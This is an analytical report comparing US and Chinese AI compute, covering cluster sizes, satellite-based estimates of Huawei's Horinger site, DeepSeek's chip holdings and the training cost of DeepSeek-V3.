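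The table shows how China's 14% share of accessed compute at the end of 2025 would change if one source were at either end of its range and the other three stayed at ChinaTalk's medians. The range for smuggling comes from Epoch AI, and the other ranges come from ChinaTalk.

| Source | Range (H100e) | China's accessed share |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 395,000–570,000 | 14–15% |
| Chinese-made chips | 560,000–1.1 million | 13–15% |
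| Smuggled chips | 290,000–1.6 million | 13–20% |
| Offshore rental | 600,000–1.8 million | 12–18% |

Smuggling and rental each change China's estimated share by 6 or 7 percentage points, several times as much as the two sources that analysts can measure best. King's lower bound for rental would give a share of 12%, and the upper bound an implausible 54%.

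## Did the gap between the largest US and Chinese AI clusters widen?

The gap widened, though not steadily. In mid-2023, the largest known US cluster had at most about 2.4 times as much compute as the largest known Chinese one. By the end of November 2026, it had about 12 times as much. The ratio falls to about 3 to 1 if Chinese companies use all of a large site in Malaysia.

### Why the largest cluster matters

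A country's total compute doesn't show how quickly one of its developers can train a model. A training run of 10^27 FLOP, on chips achieving 40% of their 16-bit rating, would take 20 days at the largest US site, which has about 1,475,000 H100e. The same run would take almost eight months at the largest Chinese site with a published estimate, which has 123,000 H100e. Ten more sites of that size would let China train more models at once, but each run at a single site would still take almost eight months.

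However, developers rarely need a whole cluster for one training run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned clusters had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs required. If that pattern still holds, a Chinese cluster a tenth the size of the largest US cluster could just match the largest US training run, but would have no capacity left for experiments or users.

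The largest cluster also matters less if developers can spread a training run over several sites. Google reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 this way, as did OpenAI with GPT-4.5. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* expects the practice to spread because companies will struggle to get enough electricity for a single huge site. Analysts might then have to compare companies' total compute instead of their largest clusters.

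Linking sites wouldn't necessarily help China catch up, because US companies can link theirs too. The two Chinese sites with the largest published estimates have about 204,000 H100e between them. The two largest US sites have about 2.5 million, so the ratio would still be about 12 to 1.

### The forecasts

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, published in April 2025, found that the performance of leading clusters had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019. About half of this growth came from more chips and half from faster ones. The paper projected this trend forward from xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips in March 2025.

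| Date | Leading cluster (H100e) | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 600 MW |
| June 2027 | 1 million | 500,000 | 1 GW |
| June 2028 | 3 million | 800,000 | 2 GW |
| June 2030 | 20 million | 2 million | 9 GW |

The paper predicted that the United States would keep its lead for at least another six years, partly because chip restrictions make large clusters more expensive for Chinese companies. It didn't forecast the size of China's largest cluster, and the trend implies a wider gap only if that cluster grows less than 2.5-fold a year.

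The extrapolation has been too low so far. By mid-2026, the largest US site had about 1.1 million H100e, more than twice the predicted size and about a year ahead of the extrapolation. Epoch AI finds that the record size has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year.

In October 2024, Kevin Xu, who writes the technology newsletter Interconnected, made a more direct prediction in *The US-China AI Gap Widens in 2026* (Xu, 2024). He expected the gap to widen in 2026 and linked this to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. His forecast was about AI generally, but the largest clusters are a fair test of it because companies build them with the newest chips.

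### The largest known clusters since 2023

| Date | Largest known US site | H100e | Largest known Chinese site | H100e | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Frontier, Oak Ridge | 14,600 | Not named | 6,000–14,600 | 1 to 2.4 |
| June 2024 | Meta GenAI 2024a | 24,600 | Not named | 6,000–24,600 | 1 to 4 |
| July 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 | VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 21,000 | Up to 14 |
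| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 | VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 123,000 | 3.8 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 123,000 | 6.2 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 123,000 | 12 |

The Chinese figures for 2023 and 2024 are ranges because Epoch AI removes the names of Chinese clusters from its older dataset and rounds their sizes to protect its sources. The lower end is about 6,000 H100e, the size of Sunway OceanLight, a Chinese supercomputer that was the world's largest in June 2021. The upper end is the size of the world's largest known cluster at each date, which was American, so no known Chinese cluster could have been larger.

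Both ends of this comparison are uncertain. OceanLight's processors serve mainly as ordinary computer processors, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes it as unclear whether they should count as AI chips. The paper's dataset also included less than 4% of Google's TPUs, so it probably missed some of the largest US clusters. Epoch AI's newer data put one Google site at 80,000 H100e in August 2024, more than three times the size of Meta's cluster in June 2024.

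The ratio of 14 to 1 for July 2025 may be too high, because an unnamed Chinese cluster could have been larger than VNET's 21,000 H100e. The later rows are easier to compare, since Epoch AI estimated them with similar methods. They cover whole sites, which Epoch AI defines as groups of buildings usually less than 10 kilometres apart. The buildings at a site may not be linked, so the site's total compute is an upper limit on the size of any cluster there.

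On these figures, China narrowed the gap considerably in late 2025. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that three more buildings opened at this site in Inner Mongolia in November and December, raising its compute almost sixfold. ByteDance may own and use the chips, though Epoch AI labels this speculative.

The estimate of 123,000 H100e requires about 160,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. If chips take four months to go from sale to use, that would be about 40% of all 910Cs sold by the start of August 2025. One site could have received that many, but some of its racks may have been filled later than Epoch AI assumes. If only half the chips were in place by December, the ratio was nearly 8 to 1 instead of 3.8 to 1.

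Xu's prediction for 2026 was right on this measure. The largest US site tripled in size between December 2025 and November 2026, while the estimate for VNET stayed the same. Epoch AI's latest listed satellite image of VNET is from May, when another building was nearly finished. If that building has since opened and is average in size among the buildings still to come, VNET has about 176,000 H100e and the ratio of the largest US site to VNET is about 8 to 1, still twice what it was in December 2025.

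Blackwell chips explain much of the widening, but not all of it. According to IFP, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on older Hopper chips in December 2025, so most of Blackwell's effect was still to come. Colossus 2 then grew to 1,475,000 H100e with Blackwell chips. But Amazon, which uses its own Trainium chips, expanded New Carlisle to 818,000 H100e by November, and that expansion alone would have widened the ratio to almost 7 to 1.

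The gap could narrow again briefly in 2027. Epoch AI projects that VNET will have 388,000 H100e by September 2027 and the largest US site about 2 million by October, a ratio of 5 to 1. It then expects a US site with 3.5 million H100e in November, returning the ratio to 9 to 1. China's other known plans are smaller. DeepSeek reportedly intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026). At about 0.5 H100e each, 160,000 chips would provide about 80,000 H100e.

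### The Horinger study

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) is the most detailed public study of a large Chinese site. Cottier and Bye examined a Huawei campus near Hohhot, also in Inner Mongolia, that has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. Huawei hasn't published the number of chips there, so they estimated it from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images.

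This works because nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove. AI servers can use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the average server, so their buildings need much more cooling. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone because its buildings had few or no cooling towers. In the other two zones, they found four apparently complete buildings and used the type, size and number of cooling units to estimate how much computing equipment each could support.

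| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| IT power that the cooling of four buildings can support | 286 MW |
| Power in use if 76% of the racks are occupied | 216 MW |
| Power of the three buildings already running | 170 MW |
| Chips in those three buildings | 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs |
| Total compute | 81,000 H100e |

According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the 76% is the reported occupancy rate for the Horinger New Area, the district around the campus. The rate may be different for these buildings, since the district also has data centres without AI chips. The three running buildings would hold about 107,000 H100e if all their racks were full.

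Cottier and Bye judged which buildings were running by looking for signs of active cooling in the images. Water vapour above one cooling tower showed that the tower was in use. Coloured "ghosts" around the fans at other towers showed that the blades were turning, because moving objects leave colour traces in this kind of image. The fourth building showed neither sign. A local government notice implied that its construction was complete by September 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to open in December and raise the total to 104,000 H100e.

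Cottier and Bye inferred the chip types from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that each chip went into use four months after its sale. This method suggests that the first building has a mixture of 910Cs and older 910Bs, and the others have only 910Cs. The 910Cs provide almost all the compute, since 105,000 of them at 0.76 H100e each is about 80,000 H100e.

As a check, they compared the result with Huawei's total output. Huawei had shipped an estimated 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have received about 11% of them. That share is plausible for a flagship site, but 5% or 20% would be too, so the comparison can't confirm the estimate.

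Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 7% of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. The 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, which would be 3% to 13% of Colossus 2. Even at the high end, Colossus 2 would be almost eight times as large, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact estimate.

The evidence for Colossus 2 is also better. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes the number of chips from SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing, which describes 110,000 GB200s, 110,000 GB300s and an expansion of at least 220,000 GB300s. Together these equal 1.11 million H100e, the figure used in the comparison. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate to 1.475 million, which reduces Horinger's proportion to 5.5%.

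Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and concluded that only VNET Bayin Ulanqab and another Huawei campus, at Wuhu, were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. By Epoch AI's own figures, VNET is about 50% larger than Horinger, but the difference will shrink to less than 20% when Horinger's fourth building opens.

### Why the power gap is so much smaller

Everlyn and colleagues count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, which suggests a gap of only 2.3 to 1. But a gigawatt in China provides less AI compute than one in the United States, for reasons that can be seen at the largest sites.

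| Site | IT power | Compute (H100e) | H100e per megawatt | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 | Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 | Huawei 910C |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 | Huawei 910C |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 MW | 32,000 | 190 | Nvidia H20 |

Colossus 2 has 5.6 times as much power as VNET and gets 2.1 times as much compute from each megawatt, which together give the 12 to 1 ratio in compute. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes H20s, which provide even less rated compute per megawatt.

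The power estimates are also uncertain. About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). An error of that size at VNET would put the power ratio between 4 and 8 to 1, still well above 2.3 to 1.

The difference in efficiency explains only part of the contrast at the national level. Pilz and Khan estimate that the United States has 11 times as much installed compute as China, which implies that it gets almost five times as much AI compute from each gigawatt of data-centre capacity. If US chips provide about twice as much compute per megawatt, the remaining factor of more than two must come from China using a smaller proportion of its capacity for AI.

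This is plausible because, as Everlyn and colleagues explain, Chinese operators originally built data centres to rent in small units to many customers, while US companies have had campuses of several hundred megawatts for years. The 99 AI sites that Epoch AI tracks, most of them in the United States, have 20.4 gigawatts of capacity including cooling. AI chips probably account for only about an eighth of China's 24 gigawatts of capacity.

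Chinese companies routinely finish 100-megawatt data centres in under a year, and Everlyn and colleagues list about 20 gigawatts of further projects with completion dates. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that China can build quickly. But a shortage of chips has so far kept China from having the largest clusters, and more construction alone wouldn't close the chip gap.

Newer Huawei chips may make power a worse guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI expects a fifth AI building at Horinger, which would use the slower Ascend 950DT chips, to add 135 megawatts in early 2028 but only 37,000 H100e, or about 270 H100e per megawatt.

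### Huawei's linked systems

Huawei partly makes up for slower chips by linking more of them. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* reports that Huawei's CloudMatrix384, which connects 384 910C chips, is nearly twice as fast as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 NVL72 but uses much more power.

Comparing systems in this way doesn't change a site's total compute, because the H100e total already includes every chip. According to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute*, Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can link up to 8,192 chips. At about 0.5 H100e per chip, that equals about 4,100 H100e, or 0.3% of Colossus 2, so a developer would still need hundreds of these systems to match it.

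Better links could let Huawei's chips run closer to their rated speed. If this made each chip 50% more productive relative to Nvidia's, the ratio between the largest US and Chinese sites would fall from 12:1 to 8:1. There is no evidence of an advantage that large. Using DeepSeek's test result for the 910C instead of the chip's rated speed would raise the ratio to 15:1.

Some Chinese companies also advertise systems by chip count, which can make the systems seem more powerful than they are. Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, showed a 100,000-chip cluster in 2026. Its 60,000-chip cluster in Zhengzhou was already running in April, according to *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (Ma, 2026). Even if Sugon's chips were as fast as the 910C, 100,000 of them would provide only 76,000 H100e.

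### Undisclosed sites

Analysts may have missed a larger Chinese site. Epoch AI's database covered only 26% of the world's AI compute in March 2026, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. Tom's Hardware reports in *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* that Chinese authorities have approved plans for about 80,500 of Nvidia's restricted H100s and H200s at one location in Xinjiang. If completed, this site would be about the size of Horinger.

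A bigger candidate is a 1-gigawatt data centre that the Chinese developer Z.ai has reportedly built with Chinese chips at an undisclosed location. At VNET's efficiency, a full gigawatt would provide about 560,000 H100e and reduce the ratio to 2.6 to 1. But that would require about 730,000 910Cs, four-fifths of all those sold by March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* says that only part of the site is switched on. If a fifth of it were running, the working cluster would be slightly smaller than VNET's.

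Chip supply limits how much any hidden site could change the result. To bring the ratio back to 3.8 to 1, its level in December 2025, a site would need about 390,000 H100e, or more than half of the 910Cs sold by March 2026. All 907,000 of those chips would together provide less than half the compute of Colossus 2. A hidden site could therefore make the gap much smaller than 12 to 1 but is very unlikely to put China ahead.

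### Clusters abroad

The objection that Chinese companies use foreign clusters could change the result more than either of the other two. Epoch AI's data include DayOne Nusajaya, a site in Johor, Malaysia, that had 34,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 280,000 in January 2026. Epoch AI projected 490,000 for October 2026, four times its estimate for VNET.

Epoch AI doesn't name the users of the Nusajaya site. ByteDance uses an Oracle cluster in Johor, according to ChinaTalk, but that cluster could be at another site. If Chinese companies used all of Nusajaya, the largest US site would have had at most 2.9 times as much compute as the largest site available to them at the end of 2024, 1.7 times in January 2026 and about 3 times in November. The gap would have widened during 2026 but been no larger than two years earlier.

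That is an upper limit on Nusajaya's contribution, because other customers may rent some of its chips. If Chinese customers used only half of the projected capacity, the November ratio would rise to 6 to 1. Using Grunewald's estimate of 250,000 B300e for the largest cluster shared by Oracle and ByteDance in Southeast Asia would instead lower the ratio to 2.4 to 1. The November 2026 licence rule could prevent such sites from receiving the chips they need to keep up with US growth.

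## How much compute do individual Chinese developers have?

At the end of 2026, the five Chinese developers with the most compute have on average about a tenth as much as the top five US developers, according to projections in Pilz and Khan's report for IFP. ByteDance has more than half of the Chinese group's total. There is no public sign that China has begun to pool its chips into one national AI effort, which the AI Futures Project expected to start in 2026.

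### From a national total to a training run

A developer can train only with chips it controls, and it needs many of those for other work. Suppose a country has 1 million H100e. Half of them run services such as video recommendation, and five AI developers share the rest equally, so each has 100,000. If each developer uses half of its chips to serve users, it has 50,000 left for research and training. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that the final training run may take a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model. If the share is a fifth, each developer could use all 50,000 H100e for final training for about 73 days a year.

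Suppose another country has 500,000 H100e but gives them all to one developer, which also uses half to serve users and a fifth of the rest for its final run. That run can be five times as large, although the country has half as much compute.

For the same reason, a national shortage doesn't necessarily prevent a large training run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls have less effect on individual training runs than on a whole ecosystem. A company can protect its most important run by taking chips away from experiments or users.

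### Projections for the end of 2026

Pilz and Khan give their projections in B300e, which the table converts to H100e at 2.5 H100e per B300. Using IFP's earlier rate of 3.8 would raise the H100e figures by about half but leave the ratios unchanged.

| Developer | B300e | H100e | US average relative to this developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five US developers, average | 1,370,000 | 3.4 million | 1 to 1 |
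| ByteDance's Seed team | 350,000 | 875,000 | 4 to 1 |
| Top five Chinese developers, average | 130,000 | 325,000 | 10 to 1 |
| Top five Chinese developers without Seed, average | 75,000 | 188,000 | 18 to 1 |
| DeepSeek | 35,000 | 88,000 | 39 to 1 |

The 10 to 1 ratio (80% range 6 to 18) is higher than the 8 to 1 that Pilz and Khan estimate for the two countries' accessed compute. This suggests that China's leading developers have a smaller share of their country's compute than the leading US developers have of theirs, but the difference may not be real because 8 to 1 is well inside the range.

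The average also doesn't show how far ByteDance is ahead of other Chinese developers. Seed, the team that builds its AI models, has ten times as much compute as DeepSeek. ByteDance can probably afford 350,000 B300s, which would cost about $23 billion at IFP's price of $530,000 for a server with eight of them. Its capital spending could reach $70 billion in 2026, up from roughly $25 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Aesop Academy (2026).

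ByteDance has more trouble getting chips than money. Chinese companies together acquired an estimated 450,000 to 500,000 B300e in 2026 from legal imports, Huawei and smuggling, so Seed's 350,000 would be hard to assemble inside China. The figure is more plausible if Seed rents a lot of compute. By Grunewald's estimate, the largest cluster that ByteDance shares with Oracle could supply most of it.

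Most other Chinese developers are short of both chips and money. Chan testified to a US House committee in April 2026 that start-ups in particular had limited capital. Even Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

The gap between the top five developers in each country falls to about 6 to 1 when Pilz and Khan measure it by memory bandwidth, on which H20s and Huawei chips compare better. The 6 to 1 ratio is a better guide to how many users the developers can serve, while the 10 to 1 ratio is a better guide to how large a model they can train.

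### DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently described the company's hardware to investors at a meeting whose minutes leaked in July 2026. According to the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months (Zhang, *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*). ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Huawei had also allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s.

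Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when Zhang wrote about them. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round days after the comments went viral. The suspension makes it more likely that the leak was genuine, but it doesn't confirm the numbers.

| DeepSeek's chips | Number | B300e |
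|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H-series equivalents, July 2026 | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| Ascend 950s that Huawei allocated | 16,000 | 3,200 |
| Ascend 950DTs planned for Inner Mongolia | 160,000 | 32,000 |

These conversions treat an H-series chip as one H100e and an Ascend 950 as half of one. Liang's estimate for the 16,000 Huawei chips was slightly higher, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series (Blackwell) chips. Cunningham calculates that it takes 4.5 to 5.1 Ascend 950s to match the rated speed of one Blackwell chip, so the 16,000 would be equivalent to 3,100 to 3,600 Blackwell chips.

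On these figures, DeepSeek had about 11,000 B300e in July, or 8,000 if the 20,000 H-series equivalents already included the Huawei chips. It would have to triple or quadruple its compute in five months to reach Pilz and Khan's 35,000 B300e. Recent deliveries suggest it could come close. If DeepSeek received 10,000 to 20,000 H-series equivalents in two months and kept up that pace until December, it would end the year with 18,000 to 31,000 B300e.

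The Huawei order probably won't arrive soon enough to close the gap. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes the cluster as planned, with timing that depends on Huawei's production. Huawei can make only hundreds of thousands of 950DTs in 2026, and the order could take more than a year to fill, according to a Ukrainian version of Bloomberg's report (Sizov, 2026, *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*). To get from 11,000 to 35,000 B300e with these chips alone, DeepSeek would need about 119,000 of them, or three-quarters of the order, by the end of December.

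DeepSeek could also buy more Nvidia chips. According to ChinaTalk, Liang told the investors that the company can "acquire some noncompliant chips". About 24,000 B300s would cost $1.6 billion at IFP's server price, or twice that on the black market, and DeepSeek raised more than $7 billion in May. Pilz and Khan's figure of 35,000 is therefore possible, but higher than the public evidence supports.

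The minutes also put DeepSeek's compute at around one-twentieth of what leading US companies use for comparable results. Liang may have been comparing the compute that goes into individual models. He can't have been comparing total holdings, since 20,000 H100e is only about 1/85 of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

The Inner Mongolia chips may add little to DeepSeek's training capacity even when they arrive. TechNode reports that the company plans to use them for inference and has no current plan to train on them. They are also much better suited to inference. In Cunningham's model, Nvidia's GB300, which contains the B300, generates text about three times as fast as a 950DT but trains eight to ten times as fast. All 160,000 chips would therefore equal roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's for inference, but only 16,000 to 20,000 for training.

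Huawei chips could still help indirectly by freeing Nvidia chips for training. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's paying customers use 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, and that the 16,000 Huawei chips already allocated could plausibly handle this demand. They could also do much of the work in later stages of training, when a model generates large numbers of answers for other software to score.

### How US companies divide their compute

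Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that even the leading US developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data.

OpenAI's figure is the most reliable because the company disclosed its data-centre capacity, which was 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI converts this to 1.7 million H100e, or 10–15% of the compute then operating worldwide. Anthropic probably had at least 1 million H100e and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned far more, but about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, and some of the rest ran services such as recommendations. Epoch AI therefore thinks Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, used slightly less than half of that compute. Meta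 also divided its chips between new AI models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

These estimates fit Pilz and Khan's projection. Epoch AI's figures put the five developers' total at no more than about 6.4 million H100e, or 1.3 million each on average. To reach the projected average of 3.4 million one year later, they would have to grow their compute at least 2.6-fold, about the same as the growth in the world's stock. The projection may even be low, because Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple their compute in 2026.

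Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. This is roughly right for the end of 2025 if the Chinese total covers only compute installed in China, which ChinaTalk put at 1.82 million H100e. Including chips rented abroad, Chinese companies had about 1.6 times as much compute as OpenAI.

US compute is also becoming more concentrated without any government plan. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for 15–20% of operating compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, that share will double in two and a half years.

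### Has China pooled its compute?

The AI Futures Project expected China to make up for much of its chip shortage by concentrating its chips. In its scenario, China starts doing this in 2026 and has nearly finished by 2027. It puts 10% of the world's compute, two-thirds of its 15% share, into a single project. The leading US developer has 15–20% of the world's compute, at most twice as much as the Chinese project.

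The AI Futures Project chose this assumption partly because it was favourable to China. The project wanted to show that the United States would stay ahead even if China centralised quickly and US companies barely centralised.

China now has too little compute for one project to have 10% of the world's stock, as in the scenario. If the world's stock is 52 million H100e at the end of 2026, the project would need 5.2 million. Pilz and Khan's 8 to 1 ratio implies that Chinese companies can use about 4.9 million in total, including chips they rent abroad, assuming that the United States has three-quarters of the world's stock. Seed, the largest Chinese developer with a published estimate, has about 1.7% of the world's compute. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2026, it has about 13%, or eight times as much as Seed.

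Chinese developers also still compete for chips. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), an unofficial translation, Liang complains that far too many Chinese companies are spreading resources thin by building their own models. He expects three or four serious competitors to remain because the others will find the business unprofitable, rather than because Beijing will merge them. According to ChinaTalk, Huawei allocated more Ascend 950s to larger internet companies than to DeepSeek.

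The chips are spread widely. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, reported training a model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, which Cunningham thinks were probably Huawei 910Bs or similar. At about 0.35 H100e each, they would equal roughly 7,000 B300e, not much less than DeepSeek's apparent total in July.

The Chinese government influences who gets compute. A state AI fund was among DeepSeek's investors in May, although Liang contributed 40% of the money and told investors the government wouldn't give him a cent. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* cites reports that officials told developers to use Chinese chips for inference while considering whether to let them have Nvidia's H200s for advanced research. That policy steers companies towards particular chips but doesn't combine their holdings.

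The National Data Administration's platform for assigning work to data centres is the closest thing China has to a national pool of compute. Its 110 exaflops equal about 111,000 H100e, or 0.6% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article by the data-centre contractor Introl, cites utilisation as low as 20% at some Chinese facilities. The platform could put idle chips to use, but it would be much less useful for training one very large model.

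Chips from different Chinese manufacturers use different software, connections and number formats, so operators can't simply join them into one training cluster. Cunningham finds that existing platforms can send separate jobs to different kinds of chip, but finds little public evidence of anyone training a single model across several manufacturers' chips. A national project could still use mixed chips for experiments and inference, and keep its large groups of identical chips for the main training run.

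If the top five Chinese developers merged their compute, they would have only 650,000 B300e, or about 3% of the world's total. That is less than half of what the average top-five US developer has, and some of it is in foreign data centres that Beijing doesn't control. A secret project to pool compute could exist, and the AI Futures Project didn't expect pooling to be nearly complete until 2027.

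## What does DeepSeek-V3's training cost show about Chinese compute?

In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained DeepSeek-V3, a language model that roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on standard tests, for $5.576 million. The figure is a credible estimate of the cost of renting the chips for one training run. It excludes the research that led to that run, so it is a poor guide to how much compute DeepSeek had and an even worse guide to how much China had.

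### How DeepSeek calculated the figure

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplies the hours that Nvidia H800 chips spent on the model by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
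| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to give the kind of answers people want. The total GPU time for training DeepSeek-V3 equals about 57 days of continuous work on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s.

DeepSeek trained on its own cluster, so the $2 price is an estimate of what the chip time was worth, not an amount it paid. At Epoch AI's price range of $25,000 to $35,000 per H800, the 2,048 chips would have cost $51–72 million to buy, but DeepSeek could keep using them after the run. If the chips last four years, the run used about 4% of their working life, worth $2–3 million. Servers, networking and electricity could plausibly make up the rest of the $5.6 million.

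DeepSeek acknowledges in its technical report that the total excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers change or remove one part of a design to measure its effect. Heim and Huang wrote in January 2025 that it also excludes staff, data and infrastructure setup. Bank of America called the cost claim "misleading" because it left out research, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That criticism applies more to many of the headlines than to DeepSeek, which disclosed that exclusion when it published the total.

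*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the excluded experiments, in which DeepSeek tested 8-bit arithmetic on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it to train V3. DeepSeek trained each model for about 1 trillion tokens. The larger model takes about 155 billion operations per token and V3 takes 250 billion, so one run of the larger model needed about 4% as much arithmetic as V3's pre-training. DeepSeek also needed a 16-bit run for comparison, which brings the test to about 8%. Twelve experiments of that size would have used about as much compute as the final run.

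If the final run used at most a fifth of the project's compute, as Cunningham's estimate implies, developing V3 required at least $28 million worth of chip time.

### Checking the chip-hours

The usual rule for training compute gives:

6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing by the pre-training time gives the speed that each chip would have had to sustain:

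3.3 × 10^24 FLOP ÷ (2,664,000 hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 343 trillion operations per second

In training, DeepSeek's H800 chips achieved about 35% of their 16-bit rating of 989 trillion operations per second. But DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic at 8 bits, and the chips achieved only 17% of their 8-bit rating.

Such a low percentage is plausible for this model. Its mixture-of-experts design sends tokens between servers so often that, without special scheduling, the chips would spend about as much time communicating as calculating. DeepSeek overlapped communication with calculation, but it had to reserve part of each chip for communication, and it kept some calculations at higher precision. The claim would be suspicious if it implied very high utilisation, as it would if DeepSeek had reported 500,000 GPU-hours, which would have required the chips to run at 92% of their 8-bit rating.

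Other calculations give similar results. Zhao and colleagues' figure of 250 billion operations per token implies 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 13% more than the simple rule gives, probably because it includes comparing tokens with one another. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general scaling formulas to predict 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, 10% fewer chip-hours than DeepSeek reported.

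These checks show that the published numbers are consistent, but they can't prove that they are true. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of tokens it was trained on. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as many tokens as it reported, the run would have taken twice as much compute. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* can't confirm that DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, but calculates that DeepSeek's methods would make the reported efficiency possible on that hardware.

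### The reaction in January 2025

The cost figure became famous after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. A week later, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. That day Nvidia's shares fell 18%, erasing $589 billion of its market value, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*.

Investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips if they could train a leading model so cheaply. The Christian Science Monitor's *China’s DeepSeek impresses. But is a ‘fast follow’ good enough in AI?* (2025) described the release as a challenge to US AI spending and to the effectiveness of export controls. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* argued that R1 showed how rapidly China could innovate around hardware restrictions. Many commentators thought the controls had failed and simply fuelled Chinese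 innovation, according to *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI.

### How unusual was V3's efficiency?

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million H800 hours with the 30.84 million H100 hours that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. V3 used about one-eleventh as many GPU hours, on slightly worse chips.

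Most of the saving came from doing less arithmetic. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. Llama therefore needs 9.8 times as many operations per token, by Zhao and colleagues' figures, and Meta trained it on a similar number of tokens. DeepSeek's chips did only slightly more arithmetic per hour than Meta's.

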